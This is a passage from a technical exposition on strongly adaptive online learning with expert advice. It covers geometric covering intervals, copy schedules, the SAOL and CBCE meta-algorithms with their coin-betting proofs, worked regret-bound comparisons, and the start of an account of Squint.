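| All | $t(T-t+1)$ | 25,005,000 | 1 |
| One per starting round | $t$ | 5,000 | 1 |
| Geometric covering | $1+\lfloor\log_2 t\rfloor$ | 13 | at most $2\log_2(\lvert I\rvert+2)$ |

Over the whole 10,000 rounds, one copy per starting round requires about 50 million updates of a copy, and the geometric set requires 123,631.

### The covering lemma

The last entry in the table uses a lemma of Daniely and colleagues. Any interval $[a,b]$ splits into consecutive geometric covering intervals whose lengths at least double at each step and then at least halve at each step, except that the two longest, in the middle, may be equal.

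A short proof uses binary notation. Let $2^n$ be the length of the longest covering intervals that fit inside $[a,b]$. At most two of them fit, because covering intervals of length $2^n$ pair up into covering intervals of length $2^{n+1}$, and if three neighbours fitted, two of them would form a longer interval that also fits. These one or two intervals are the middle of the split. Fewer than $2^n$ rounds remain on each side, since otherwise another interval of length $2^n$ would fit there.

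The number of rounds left over on the left is a sum of distinct powers of two. We cover these rounds with intervals of those lengths, ordered from the shortest, which starts at $a$, to the longest, which is next to the middle. The middle starts at a multiple of $2^n$, and any pieces between a given piece and the middle have lengths that are multiples of that piece's length. Each piece therefore starts at a multiple of its own length, which makes it a covering interval. The right side works the same way, with the longest piece first.

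The interval $[5,21]$ splits into five covering intervals, of lengths 1, 2, 8, 4 and 2. The longest covering interval inside it is 8–15. Three rounds remain on the left, and $3=1+2$ gives the pieces 5 and 6–7. Six rounds remain on the right, and $6=4+2$ gives 16–19 and 20–21.

To bound the number of pieces, let the growing run have $p$ pieces, including the longest, and let the shrinking run have $q$. The lengths in each run are distinct powers of two, so the runs contain at least $2^p-1$ and $2^q-1$ rounds. Hence $2^p+2^q\le|I|+2$. Neither $p$ nor $q$ can exceed $\log_2(|I|+2)$, which gives the limit of $2\log_2(|I|+2)$ pieces that Neuteboom uses. Because $2^p+2^q$ is at least $2\cdot2^{(p+q)/2}$, the limit can be lowered to $2\log_2(|I|+2)-2$. The interval $[1,30]$, Daniely and colleagues' illustration, reaches this lower limit with eight pieces of lengths 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

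### Adding up the pieces

Suppose that the regret on every piece is at most a constant times the square root of its length. In each run the lengths at least halve from one piece to the next, starting from at most $|I|$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\sqrt{|J_i|}\ \le\ 2\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\sqrt{2^{-n}|I|}\ =\ \frac{2\sqrt2}{\sqrt2-1}\sqrt{|I|}\ \approx\ 6.83\sqrt{|I|}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of pieces because most of the regret comes from the few longest ones. The calculation is loose, since it bounds the longest piece in each run by $|I|$ even though the two runs share the interval's rounds. The exact worst-case constant is $2+\sqrt2$, about 3.41, which intervals of the form $[1,2^n-2]$ approach as $n$ grows.

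The example of experts A and B, who change places after 500 of 1,000 rounds, shows what the constant factor means. The interval from 501 to 1,000 splits into nine pieces:

- 501, 502–503 and 504–511
- 512–767
- 768–895, 896–959, 960–991, 992–999 and 1,000

Each copy starts with equal weights and has to learn again that B is now the better expert. If each copy runs Hedge tuned to its own length, the base regrets add up to about 17. A single copy started in round 501 and tuned for 500 rounds would have regret 6.8.

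The forecaster's loss may be lower than this sum suggests. A new copy starts in round 768 with no record of earlier losses, but the copy for 512–1,023 is still running and has already concentrated its weight on B. If the meta-algorithm keeps its weight on that older copy, it has negative regret to the new one. The proof can't use this, because it compares the forecaster only with copies whose intervals lie inside $I$.

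When the regret bound on a piece does not shrink with the piece's length, the total bound grows with the number of pieces. Under mix loss, a copy of Hedge has regret of at most $\ln K$ on its interval, whatever the length. The interval from 5,001 to 10,000 splits into 13 pieces, so with 16 experts the base regret can reach $13\ln16$, or about 36, before any meta-regret. Fixed Share with switching rate $1/t$ does not split the interval, and its total regret there is at most 12.

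Much the same happens with strongly curved losses, because the base regret on a piece $J$ is of order $\ln|J|$, which hardly shrinks when the length halves. Summing over the pieces multiplies the bound by up to $2\log_2(|I|+2)$. The regret bounds for curved losses in the recent paper *Dual Adaptivity* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still contain this factor, as the term $2\lceil\log_2(|I|+1)\rceil$, and are of order $\ln b\,\ln|I|$ on an interval that ends in round $b$.

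Bounds that depend on variance lie in between. Squint, a forecaster that averages over many learning rates, has static regret to expert $k$ of order $\sqrt{V\ln K}+\ln K$, apart from a term in $\ln\ln T$. Here $V$ is the sum of the squares $(h_t-\ell_{t,k})^2$. On an easy sequence $V$ can be far smaller than the number of rounds. Nothing forces it to shrink geometrically from piece to piece, however, so the series argument fails. What remains is the inequality

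$$\sum_{i=1}^m\sqrt{V_{J_i}}\ \le\ \sqrt{m\sum_{i=1}^m V_{J_i}}=\sqrt{m\,V_I}.$$

If a total of 100 is split equally over four pieces, the square roots add up to 20, instead of the 10 for the whole interval. The separate term $\ln K$ appears once per piece, so it grows by the full factor $m$. Neuteboom applies this to copies of Squint and obtains a base regret of order $\sqrt{\ln|I|\;V_I\ln K}+\ln|I|\ln K$, again omitting the $\ln\ln$ terms.

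A bound that depends on the best expert's loss $L$ instead of the interval's length $|I|$ also has an extra logarithmic factor. For an interval ending in round $b$, Jun and colleagues prove that their meta-algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{|I|\ln b}$, but their bound in terms of $L$ is of order $\ln b\,\sqrt L$, plus a lower-order term. That is $\sqrt{\ln b}$ times what replacing $|I|$ with $L$ in the first bound would give.

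| Bound on a piece $J$ | Bound on the whole interval $I$ | Extra factor for rounds 5,001–10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\lvert J\rvert}$ | at most $3.41\sqrt{\lvert I\rvert}$ | 2.5 |
| $\sqrt{V_J}$ | at most $\sqrt{m\,V_I}$ | up to 3.6 |
| $\ln K$ | $m\ln K$ | 13 |
| $\ln\lvert J\rvert$ | at most $m\ln\lvert I\rvert$ | up to 13 |

### Keeping only the longest copy

With the geometric set, several copies often start in the same round. In round 12, copies start for the intervals 12, 12–13 and 12–15. An older method, Hazan and Seshadhri's more efficient version of Follow the Leading History, starts one copy per round. Its schedule comes from data-streaming algorithms, which process long sequences with little memory.

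Jun and colleagues describe a family of such schedules. Let $2^{u}$ be the largest power of two that divides $t$. The copy that starts in round $t$ runs for $g\cdot2^{u}$ rounds, where the user chooses $g\ge1$. With $g=1$, the schedule keeps only the longest copy that the geometric set starts in each round, so round 12 starts only the copy for 12–15. The number of copies running in round $t$ is then the number of ones in the binary form of $t$. Round 5,000 has 5 copies running, compared with 13 for the full geometric set.

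An interval also needs fewer pieces. The interval $[5,21]$ uses the copies that start in rounds 5, 6, 8 and 16. The last copy would run for sixteen rounds, until round 31, but only its first six rounds fall in the interval. Each copy runs at least twice as long as the one before it, and the pieces don't have to get shorter again near the end of the interval because the last copy can run past it. Rounds 5,001 to 10,000 need 9 pieces instead of 13.

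In return, the base algorithm must have a good guarantee after any number of rounds, not only at the end of its planned run. Tuned Hedge lacks this guarantee. For example, on the ten rounds from 8,192 to 8,201, the only copy that starts in round 8,192 plans to run for 8,192 rounds. With 16 experts, its tuned learning rate is 0.052, and the standard bound on its regret after ten rounds is a vacuous 53. The geometric set has copies for 8,192–8,199 and 8,200–8,201, each with a suitable learning rate. Jun and colleagues note that most online algorithms have guarantees that hold at any time, and that restarting with doubled lengths often provides such a guarantee when an algorithm lacks one. In their simulations, the schedule with $g=2$ always did better than the geometric set and took about the same time.

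*Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2017) compares Hazan and Seshadhri's regret bounds for $t$ copies with those for a logarithmic number of copies. Using fewer copies increases both of the following bounds by a factor of $\ln T$. For exp-concave losses over points in $d$ dimensions, the adaptive regret rises from order $d\ln T$ to order $d(\ln T)^2$. For general convex losses, it rises from $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ to $\sqrt{T(\ln T)^3}$. The bound for general convex losses gains this factor because it depends on $T$ and not on the length of the piece, so every piece contributes the same amount. If it grew with the square root of each piece's length, the sum would not gain a logarithm.

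### Choosing the number of pieces

Zhang and colleagues' 2017 work also lets the user adjust the trade-off by choosing a base $B$. To find the round in which a copy stops, we write its starting round $t$ in base $B$, replace the last non-zero digit with 0, and add 1 to the digit before it. The copy stops just before it would make a prediction in that round. In base 10, a copy that starts in round 111 runs through round 119, one that starts in round 120 runs through round 199, and one that starts in round 200 runs through round 999. These three copies cover the interval from 111 to 832.

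In base 2 the rule gives exactly the data-streaming schedule with $g=1$. In any base, the number of copies running in round $t$ is the sum of the digits of $t$. In base 10, for example, $4+8+6=18$ copies are running in round 486. They started in rounds 100, 200, 300 and 400, in rounds 410, 420 and so on up to 480, and in rounds 481 to 486. An interval $I$ needs at most $\lceil\log_B|I|\rceil+1$ pieces. For a game of a million rounds, the worst cases are as follows.

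| Base | Most copies running at once | Most pieces in an interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 20 |
| 4 | 29 | 10 |
| 10 | 54 | 7 |
| 100 | 297 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1,998 | 3 |
| More than a million | 1,000,000 | 1 |

A larger base is most useful when the number of pieces multiplies the regret, as it does for curved losses. The regret is then of order $d(\ln T)^2/\ln B$, and the number of copies is of order $B\ln T/\ln B$. Moving from base 2 to base 4 halves the number of pieces and requires about 50% more copies. Moving from base 100 to base 1,000 saves one piece and requires nearly seven times as many copies. For general losses in $[0,1]$, with a meta-algorithm whose regret scales with the length of the piece, splitting an interval into pieces increases the regret by only a constant factor in any base, so there is little reason to use a base larger than 2.

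Zhang and colleagues recommend $B=\lceil T^{1/\gamma}\rceil$ for a small constant $\gamma$ such as 10, and describe the regret as order $d\ln T$, with no second logarithm. That is correct as $T$ grows with $\gamma$ fixed. But for a million rounds and $\gamma=10$, the base is 4 and an interval can need 10 pieces, so the extra factor remains as the constant $\gamma$.

### Longer gaps between lifetimes

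All these schedules run at least a logarithmic number of copies in some rounds. *On the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Lu and Hazan, 2023) reduces the number to order $\ln\ln T$ by spacing the lifetimes much further apart. In the simpler version of its method, the lifetimes are 4, 8, 32, 512 and 131,072 rounds, and the next is over eight billion. At most four copies with each lifetime run at once.

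The drawback is that sometimes no long-lived copy starts within a long interval. Copies with a lifetime of 131,072 rounds start only at multiples of 32,768. The interval from 49,153 to 65,535 contains no such multiple, so the proof has to cover its 16,383 rounds with copies that last at most 512. This takes more than thirty pieces, and the square roots of their lengths add up to about 750, compared with 128 for a single copy.

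In general, Lu and Hazan show that some copy covers at least the last $\sqrt{|I|}/2$ rounds of any interval. Removing that part and repeating the argument gives a recursion. If a copy covers the last $x$ of $y$ rounds with regret $r(x)$, then a function $R$ bounds the regret on all intervals whenever

$$R(y-x)+r(x)\le R(y).$$

When $x$ is a fixed fraction of $y$ and $r(x)$ is of order $\sqrt x$, the solution is of order $\sqrt y$. When $x$ is about $\sqrt y$, there are about $\sqrt y$ pieces, each with regret of about $y^{1/4}$, so the total is of order $y^{3/4}$. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this total is 1,000, compared with 100 in the first case.

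A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets where the method falls between these cases. If lifetimes grow like $2^{(1+\varepsilon)^n}$, the regret is of order $|I|^{(1+\varepsilon)/2}\sqrt{\ln T}$ and the number of copies is at most $4\log_{1+\varepsilon}\log_2T$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the extra factor $|I|^{\varepsilon/2}$ is only about 1.6 on an interval of 10,000 rounds and about 2 on an interval of a million.

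The savings appear only in extremely long games. For a million rounds, the limit on the number of copies is 126 with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 36 with $\varepsilon=0.4$, while the geometric set runs 20. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit falls below the geometric number only when $T$ exceeds about $2^{228}$. The simpler version, like the geometric set, runs up to 20 copies in a million rounds, but its guarantee is much weaker. With losses scaled to $[0,1]$, its proved bound is $36\sqrt{\ln T}\,|I|^{3/4}$, which for $T=10^6$ exceeds the length of every interval in the game. A sharper analysis might lower the constant, but the result is mainly about growth rates.

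Lu and Hazan also prove that this line of argument can't go much further. If the copy at the end of an interval covers only $x \approx y^{1/n}$ of its $y$ rounds, with regret of order $\sqrt x$ on them, then any $R$ that satisfies the recursion is at least of order $y^{1-1/(2n)}$. If lifetimes were spaced so widely that only about $\ln\ln\ln T$ copies ran, the bound would be almost linear in the length of the interval, and so almost useless. This result applies only to proofs that cover an interval piece by piece from its end, so it does not rule out other methods, such as Fixed Share for mix loss.

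### Other ways to save work

A method can avoid the sum over pieces by keeping one learner for each time scale instead of starting and stopping copies. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) does this. Each learner suits intervals of about one length, and the number of learners is still logarithmic in $T$. A rule combines them step by step from the longest scale to the shortest. Every interval has roughly the right length for one of the learners, so the analysis does not have to assemble it from shorter ones. The result also covers a forecaster that follows one expert at a time and incurs a cost $D$ whenever it switches. On every interval $I$, its expected loss, including switching costs, exceeds the best expert's loss by at most a constant times $\sqrt{(D+1)|I|\ln(KT)}$.

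Other work reduces the number of gradients computed in each round. When the forecaster chooses a point from a continuous set, each copy normally needs the gradient of the loss at its own point, so a logarithmic number of copies requires a logarithmic number of gradients per round. *Dual Adaptivity* (2025) computes only one, at the point the forecaster actually played, and every copy learns from a substitute loss built from that gradient. This is valid because, for a convex loss $f_t$ with gradient $g_t$ at the forecaster's point $x_t$, the regret to any other point $u$ in that round is at most $\langle g_t,x_t-u\rangle$.

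The method gives up some of this reduction so that it does not need to know whether the losses are curved, or how strongly. It runs several copies with different learning rates on each geometric covering interval, including twelve on an interval of 1,024 rounds. In round one million, it runs 240 copies where the plain geometric set would have 20, though all 240 use the same gradient.

In prediction with expert advice, computing fewer gradients doesn't save time, because the gradient of the forecaster's loss with respect to its weights is the vector of the experts' losses, which every copy receives anyway. Each running copy still has to update $K$ weights, so with the geometric set a round takes time of order $K\ln t$, compared with order $K$ for Hedge or Fixed Share.

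## How does a meta-algorithm choose among the copies?

Each running copy is an expert that gives advice only during its interval, so choosing among the copies is a sleeping-expert problem. Let $r_{t,J}=h_t-h_t^J$ be the forecaster's loss minus the loss of the copy for $J$ in round $t$. The meta-regret on $J$ is the sum of $r_{t,J}$ over the rounds of $J$, and the meta-algorithm must keep it small for every covering interval at once.

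For mix loss, the meta-algorithm can choose among the copies by exponential weighting with one learning rate. For losses in $[0,1]$, one rate suits only intervals of roughly one length, which limits Hazan and Seshadhri's meta-algorithm as it limits Fixed Share. Two later methods, SAOL and CBCE, also combine copies through a meta-algorithm, but SAOL gives each copy its own learning rate and CBCE uses none. Most adaptive algorithms share this arrangement of copies and meta-algorithm, as Zhang and colleagues note in *Dual Adaptivity*.

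### SAOL: a separate learning rate for each copy

Daniely and colleagues call their method the Strongly Adaptive Online Learner, or SAOL. The copy for interval $J$ has the learning rate

$$\eta_J=\min\Big\{\frac12,\frac{1}{\sqrt{|J|}}\Big\}.$$

Each round has four steps:

1. Drop the copies whose intervals have ended, and start a copy for every covering interval that begins in this round, with weight $\eta_J$.
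2. Divide the weights of the running copies by their total to get $q_{t,J}$, and average the copies' weights on the experts accordingly.
3. Observe the experts' losses and compute $r_{t,J}$ for each running copy.
4. Multiply the weight of each running copy by $1+\eta_J r_{t,J}$, and pass the losses on to the copies.

In the original version, the forecaster follows one copy, drawn at random with probabilities $q_{t,J}$. Drawing a copy this way gives the same expected loss. A copy gains weight when it does better than the forecaster and loses weight when it does worse. The weight of a copy for 16 rounds can change by 25% in a round, while the weight of a copy for 1,024 rounds can change by only 3%.

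In round 16, copies start for the intervals of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25. No older copy is running, because every covering interval that contains round 15 also ends there. The same happens at every power of two, so any meta-algorithm that uses the geometric set discards all earlier information in those rounds. In the example where experts A and B change places in round 501, the restart in round 512 erases the record of A's good period. A simulation with a change shortly before a power of two therefore makes these methods look better than they are.

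The proof of SAOL's guarantee tracks how much each copy's weight has grown. Let $P_J$ be the product of the factors $1+\eta_J r_{t,J}$ so far. It equals 1 when the copy starts and stays fixed after the copy stops. Let $\Phi$ be the sum of $P_J$ over all copies that have ever started. The weight of a running copy is $\eta_J P_J$, so the updates in round $t$ change $\Phi$ by

$$\sum_J \eta_J P_J\,r_{t,J}\;=\;(\text{total weight})\cdot\sum_J q_{t,J}\,(h_t-h_t^J)\;=\;0.$$

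The last step holds because $h_t$ is the weighted average of the copies' losses, so the gains of some copies exactly offset the losses of others. $\Phi$ therefore grows only when new copies start, and it equals the number of copies started so far. Daniely and colleagues bound this number by $t(\log_2 t+1)$, but it is below $2t$, since a copy of length 1 starts in every round, a copy of length 2 in every second round, and so on.

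At the end of $J=[a,b]$, then, $P_J$ is at most $2b$. The inequality $\ln(1+x)\ge x-x^2$, valid for $x\ge-\frac12$, gives a lower bound on $\ln P_J$:

$$\eta_J\sum_{t\in J}r_{t,J}-\eta_J^2|J|\;\le\;\ln P_J\;\le\;\ln(2b).$$

Dividing by $\eta_J$,

$$\sum_{t\in J}r_{t,J}\;\le\;\frac{\ln(2b)}{\eta_J}+\eta_J|J|.$$

This has the same form as the static bound for Hedge, with the number of copies in place of the number of experts. With $\eta_J=1/\sqrt{|J|}$ it becomes $(1+\ln(2b))\sqrt{|J|}$. Daniely and colleagues use their larger count and round up, and state the result as

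$$\sum_{t\in J}r_{t,J}\;\le\;5\log_2(b+1)\sqrt{|J|}.$$

The rounding makes the bound much looser. For a covering interval of 1,024 rounds that ends by round 10,000, the stated bound is 2,126, about twice the length of the interval. The line of the proof before the rounding gives a bound of 412, and using the exact count of copies gives 349.

All three versions grow with $\ln b$ rather than $\sqrt{\ln b}$ because the learning rate depends on the interval's length but not on the number of competing copies. Hedge's tuned rate includes $\sqrt{\ln K}$ to account for the number of experts. The last round $b$ of a covering interval is fixed when its copy starts, so SAOL could use $\eta_J=\sqrt{\ln(2b)/|J|}$, capped at ½. The same proof then gives a bound of $2\sqrt{|J|\ln(2b)}$, or 201 in the example. (When the cap applies, the interval is shorter than this bound, so the bound still holds.) Daniely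 and colleagues borrow much of their technique from Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, whose 2007 bound for a fixed collection of intervals already has the logarithm under the square root. Applied to all intervals, that method takes about $T^2$ times as long as Hedge. SAOL's extra logarithm therefore comes from its learning rate, not from running only a few copies.

### Betting on a coin

Jun and colleagues obtained the smaller bound with a different method called Coin Betting for Changing Environments (CBCE). It builds on work by Francesco Orabona and Dávid Pál, who showed in 2016 that a good strategy for a gambling game can be turned into a good forecaster.

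In the game, a gambler starts with one unit of money. In each round the gambler stakes part of it on heads or tails, and then sees the outcome $c_t$, a number between −1 and 1. A positive outcome is heads, a negative one is tails, and its size is the fraction of the stake that the gambler wins or loses. If $\beta_t$ is the fraction of the money staked, with a minus sign for tails, the gambler's wealth follows

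$$W_t=(1+\beta_t c_t)\,W_{t-1}.$$

A gambler who knew the bias of the coin could choose the best fraction in advance. Krichevsky and Trofimov published a rule in 1981 that does nearly as well without this knowledge:

$$\beta_t=\frac{c_1+\dots+c_{t-1}}{t}.$$

The gambler starts with 1 unit, stakes nothing in the first round, and afterwards stakes a fraction of the current total roughly equal to the average outcome so far, counting heads as 1 and tails as −1. If ten heads come up in a row, the fractions are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and so on up to 9/10, and the gambler ends with about 180 units. Staking everything on heads each time would have produced 1,024 units, but a single tail would have left nothing. If heads and tails alternate for ten rounds, starting with heads, the gambler ends with about 0.25 units.

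For any sequence of $n$ outcomes with sum $C$, the rule guarantees

$$W_n\;\ge\;\frac{1}{e\sqrt{\pi n}}\,\exp\Big(\frac{C^2}{2n}\Big).$$

The order of the outcomes doesn't matter, and the gambler has no parameter to set. Once $C$ is several times $\sqrt n$, the exponential outweighs the factor in front of it and the gambler's wealth is large.

### CBCE: a gambler for every copy

CBCE assigns a gambler to each copy. The coin for $J$ is, up to one modification, the regret $r_{t,J}$, so it comes up heads when the copy does better than the forecaster. The gambler bets only during the rounds of $J$, and the copy's weight depends on how much the gambler stakes on heads. Each copy also has a fixed prior weight $p_J$. In each round:

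1. The gambler for each running copy computes a stake $s_{t,J}$, which is the sum of that copy's past coins, divided by the number of rounds of $J$ up to and including this one, times the gambler's wealth.
2. The meta-algorithm sets $q_{t,J}$ proportional to $p_J\max(s_{t,J},0)$. If no stake is positive, it uses the prior weights of the running copies instead.
3. After the losses appear, the coin is $c_{t,J}=r_{t,J}$ if the stake was positive and $c_{t,J}=\max(r_{t,J},0)$ otherwise.
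4. Each gambler's wealth changes by $c_{t,J}\,s_{t,J}$.

A new copy starts with a stake of zero and usually has no influence until it has done better than the forecaster, whereas in SAOL a new copy has weight immediately.

The guarantee follows from a bound on the sum of $p_J$ times each gambler's wealth, taken over all copies, including those that haven't started yet. This sum is 1 at the beginning. Among gamblers with positive stakes, the winnings and losses cancel in the sum, because the weights are proportional to $p_J s_{t,J}$ and the weighted average of $r_{t,J}$ is zero. A gambler with a negative stake cannot win, because the coin it faces is never negative. The sum therefore never rises above 1, and no gambler can own more than $1/p_J$.

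The coins are never smaller than the regrets, so a large regret to the copy for $J$ would make that copy's gambler rich. Combining the limit on wealth with the betting guarantee gives, whenever the meta-regret is positive,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_{t\in J}r_{t,J}\big)^2}{2|J|}\;\le\;\ln\frac1{p_J}+\frac12\ln|J|+\ln(e\sqrt\pi).$$

It remains to choose the prior weights. Jun and colleagues take, for a copy that starts in round $a$,

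$$p_J=\frac{1}{Z\,a^2\,(1+\lfloor\log_2 a\rfloor)}.$$

At most $1+\lfloor\log_2 a\rfloor$ copies start in round $a$, so the weights add up to a finite number even over an endless game, and the constant $Z$ that makes them sum to 1 is less than $\pi^2/6$. The method therefore works without knowing $T$. With this choice, $\ln(1/p_J)$ is at most $3\ln b+\frac12$. The other two terms are at most $\frac12\ln b$ and 2, so

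$$\sum_{t\in J}r_{t,J}\;\le\;\sqrt{|J|\,(7\ln b+5)}.$$

Because the regret is squared in the wealth bound, the logarithm appears under the square root in the regret bound. This improves on SAOL's stated order by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln b}$, which is about 3 for $b=10{,}000$ and 3.7 for a million. According to Jun and colleagues, other researchers had suspected that running only a logarithmic number of copies would add a logarithmic factor to the regret, but CBCE runs that many without adding one.

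In the example of 1,024 rounds ending by round 10,000, the bound is 267. Little of this comes from simplifying the inequality above, which already gives 232 for the interval from 8,192 to 9,215. Most of the 232 comes from the prior weights, since $\ln(1/p_J)$ is 21 out of a total of 26 on the right-hand side. If $T=10{,}000$ were known in advance, equal weights on the 19,995 copies would lower the bound to 175.

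Jun and colleagues also analyse a gambler who does better when the copy and the forecaster have similar losses. Let $C$ be the sum of the past coins and $G$ the sum of their absolute values. This gambler stakes the fraction $\tanh\big(C/(G+2)\big)$, and the bound on the meta-regret becomes

$$\sqrt{2(1+G)\Big(\ln\frac1{p_J}+\frac12\ln(1+G)\Big)},$$

where $G$ now covers the whole interval. If the coins on the interval from 8,192 to 9,215 have a total size of 100, the bound is 69 instead of 232. It is also of order $\sqrt{L\ln b}+\ln b$, where $L$ is the copy's own loss on the interval. AdaNormalHedge has a guarantee of the same kind.

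### A shorter proof with one copy per round

Orabona gives a version of CBCE with a simpler proof. Each gambler starts with a small sum $\varepsilon_J$, and the sums add up to 1, which makes separate prior weights unnecessary. Let $y_{t,J}$ be the gambler's stake if it is positive and zero otherwise. The copies' weights are proportional to these stakes, so $\sum_J y_{t,J}\,r_{t,J}=0$ in every round. Subtracting this zero from the regret to the copy for $J$ gives

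$$\sum_{t}r_{t,J}\;=\;\sum_{t}(1-y_{t,J})\,r_{t,J}\;+\;\sum_{J'\ne J}\sum_{t}(0-y_{t,J'})\,r_{t,J'},$$

where each sum over $t$ runs over the rounds in which the copy is awake.

Each term now compares a real gambler with an imaginary one who stakes the same amount every round. For the copies other than $J$, the imaginary stake is zero, so the term is the real gambler's loss. A gambler can't lose more than the initial sum, so these terms sum to at most $\sum_{J'\neq J}\varepsilon_{J'}$. For $J$ itself, the imaginary gambler stakes one unit on heads every round and wins exactly the regret. The real gambler's winnings grow exponentially in the square of that regret, so they exceed it once it is large enough, which bounds the term. For the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, the term is at most $\sqrt{2|J|\ln(1+e|J|/\varepsilon_J)}+\varepsilon_J$.

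Orabona first applies this with one copy per starting round, each of which runs until the end of the game. With $\varepsilon_a=1/(a(a+1))$, the sums add up to exactly 1. For any interval $I=[a,b]$, the meta-regret to the copy that started in round $a$ is then at most

$$\sqrt{2|I|\ln\big(1+e\,|I|\,a(a+1)\big)}+1.$$

On the 1,000 rounds ending at round 10,000, the meta-regret is at most 230. Hedge can serve as the base algorithm if its learning rate in its $n$th round is $\sqrt{8\ln K/n}$. With 16 experts, its regret after 1,000 rounds is then at most 75, so the total regret on the interval is at most about 305. This requires running 10,000 copies in the last round instead of 14.

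The split into a sleeping-expert problem and a base problem also works when forecasters are penalized for changing their decisions. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) studies a penalty that varies from round to round. The meta-algorithm must then account for changes caused by its own reweighting, because shifting weight from one copy to another changes the decision even if both copies keep theirs fixed. The meta-algorithm's regret in this setting reduces to ordinary sleeping-expert regret when the penalty is always zero.

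### Hedge with a meta-algorithm, on any interval

With tuned Hedge as the base algorithm, the regret bound on a covering interval $J$ is the meta-regret bound plus $\sqrt{(|J|/2)\ln K}$. For 16 experts and 1,024 rounds, CBCE's meta-regret bound is about 267 and Hedge's part is about 38, for a total of about 304 (the parts are rounded). A copy of Hedge restarted at the start of $J$ would have a bound of only 38.

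For an arbitrary interval, Neuteboom adds up the bounds on its covering pieces, with the constant $2\sqrt2/(\sqrt2-1)\approx6.83$, and obtains

$$R_I\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt2}{\sqrt2-1}\Big(\sqrt{7\ln b+5}+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln K}\Big)\sqrt{|I|},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{|I|\ln b}+\sqrt{|I|\ln K}$. CBCE with Hedge is therefore strongly adaptive. SAOL with Hedge is too, with regret of order $(\ln b+\sqrt{\ln K})\sqrt{|I|}$.

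The constants are large. For 16 experts and an interval of 1,000 rounds ending at round 10,000, the bound for CBCE with Hedge is about 2,050, although the regret can never exceed 1,000. The bound is informative only for intervals longer than about 4,200 rounds. (Jun and colleagues round the constant up to 8 for the meta-regret and use a larger one for the base regret, so their theorem gives 2,470.) Replacing 6.83 with the exact worst-case constant of 3.41 halves all of these bounds, as the last column shows.

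| Meta-algorithm, with Hedge copies | Covering interval of 1,024 rounds | Any 1,000 rounds, constant 6.83 | Any 1,000 rounds, constant 3.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAOL, stated bound | 2,164 | 14,600 | 7,300 |
| SAOL, before rounding | 450 | 3,033 | 1,517 |
| SAOL with $\eta_J=\sqrt{\ln(2b)/\lvert J\rvert}$ | 239 | 1,613 | 807 |
| CBCE | 304 | 2,054 | 1,027 |
| Hedge restarted at the right moment | 38 | 37 | 37 |

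Among the meta-algorithms, only SAOL with the modified learning rate has a bound below 1,000 on an arbitrary 1,000 rounds. So CBCE has a large advantage over SAOL in the published theorems, but it disappears if SAOL is retuned. CBCE still has the practical advantage that its gamblers need no learning rate or planned stopping time.

The difference between the published bounds is easier to see in longer games. With 16 experts and a million rounds, the bound for CBCE with Hedge is informative for intervals at the end of the game that are longer than about 5,900 rounds. Daniely and colleagues' bound, which has the term $40\log_2(b+1)\sqrt{|I|}$, is informative only for such intervals of more than 650,000 rounds.

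The forecaster can do well even when the bound is uninformative. The proof adds up the worst case for every piece of the interval, in both the meta-regret and the base regret, and a single sequence may not produce them all. The bounds also have to cover sequences in which the forecaster trails a copy by a little in each round, which are the hardest to detect, whereas a clean change is much easier. In Orabona's version with one copy per round, the gambler for the copy that starts in round 501 has an initial sum of $1/(501\cdot502)$. If the forecaster lost a full unit more than this copy in each of the copy's first 21 rounds, that gambler would own 1.02 units, more than all the money in the game. The forecaster can therefore lose a full unit more than the copy for at most 20 rounds in a row from the copy's start, whereas the general bound on the meta-regret for rounds 501 to 1,000 is 141. In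 Jun and colleagues' simulations, CBCE did better than SAOL.

The theorems do establish how fast the bound grows. If an interval becomes four times as long but ends at the same round, the bound only doubles, so the bound on excess loss per round halves. The constants make the number of experts almost irrelevant. For $b=10{,}000$, the meta-regret in the bound for CBCE with Hedge is larger than the base regret unless there are more than about $10^{60}$ experts. With 16 experts, the meta-regret makes up 88% of the bound, and a better base algorithm could reduce only the remaining 12%.

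## Can Squint keep its sharper guarantee on every interval?

When the data are easy, Squint has a smaller static regret bound than Hedge. Using Squint as the base algorithm under CBCE hardly lowers the total regret bound, but Squint can keep its advantage on every interval if its own analysis handles the choice among copies, with no separate layer on top. Neuteboom did this in 2020 with an algorithm called Squint-CE, whose bound has an extra factor of $\ln|I|$ that turns out to be avoidable.

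### How Squint sets its weights

Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*, designed Squint to benefit both when the forecaster's loss is usually close to that of a good expert and when many experts are good. Earlier methods could exploit only one of these two kinds of easy data at a time.

Let $r_{t,k}=h_t-\ell_{t,k}$ be the forecaster's loss in round $t$ minus that of expert $k$. Squint keeps two running totals for each expert, the regret $R_k=\sum_t r_{t,k}$ and the variance $V_k=\sum_t r_{t,k}^2$. It also starts with a prior weight $\pi(k)$ for each expert and a prior weight $\gamma(\eta)$ for each learning rate between 0 and ½. Its weights in the next round are

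$$w_{t+1,k}\;\propto\;\pi(k)\sum_{\eta}\gamma(\eta)\,\eta\,e^{\eta R_k-\eta^2V_k}.$$

The term $\eta^2V_k$ penalises erratic experts. Suppose that over 400 rounds one expert beats the forecaster by 0.1 in every round, while another beats it by 1 in 220 rounds and loses to it by 1 in the other 180. Both have $R_k=40$, and Hedge would give them equal weight, but $V_k$ is 4 for the first expert and 400 for the second. Over the allowed learning rates, $e^{\eta R_k-\eta^2V_k}$ reaches at most $e^{19}$ for the first expert and $e$ for the second.

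$V_k$ depends on the forecaster as well as on the data, so nobody can compute it in advance. But it barely grows once the forecaster puts nearly all its weight on expert $k$, because $r_{t,k}$ is then close to zero.

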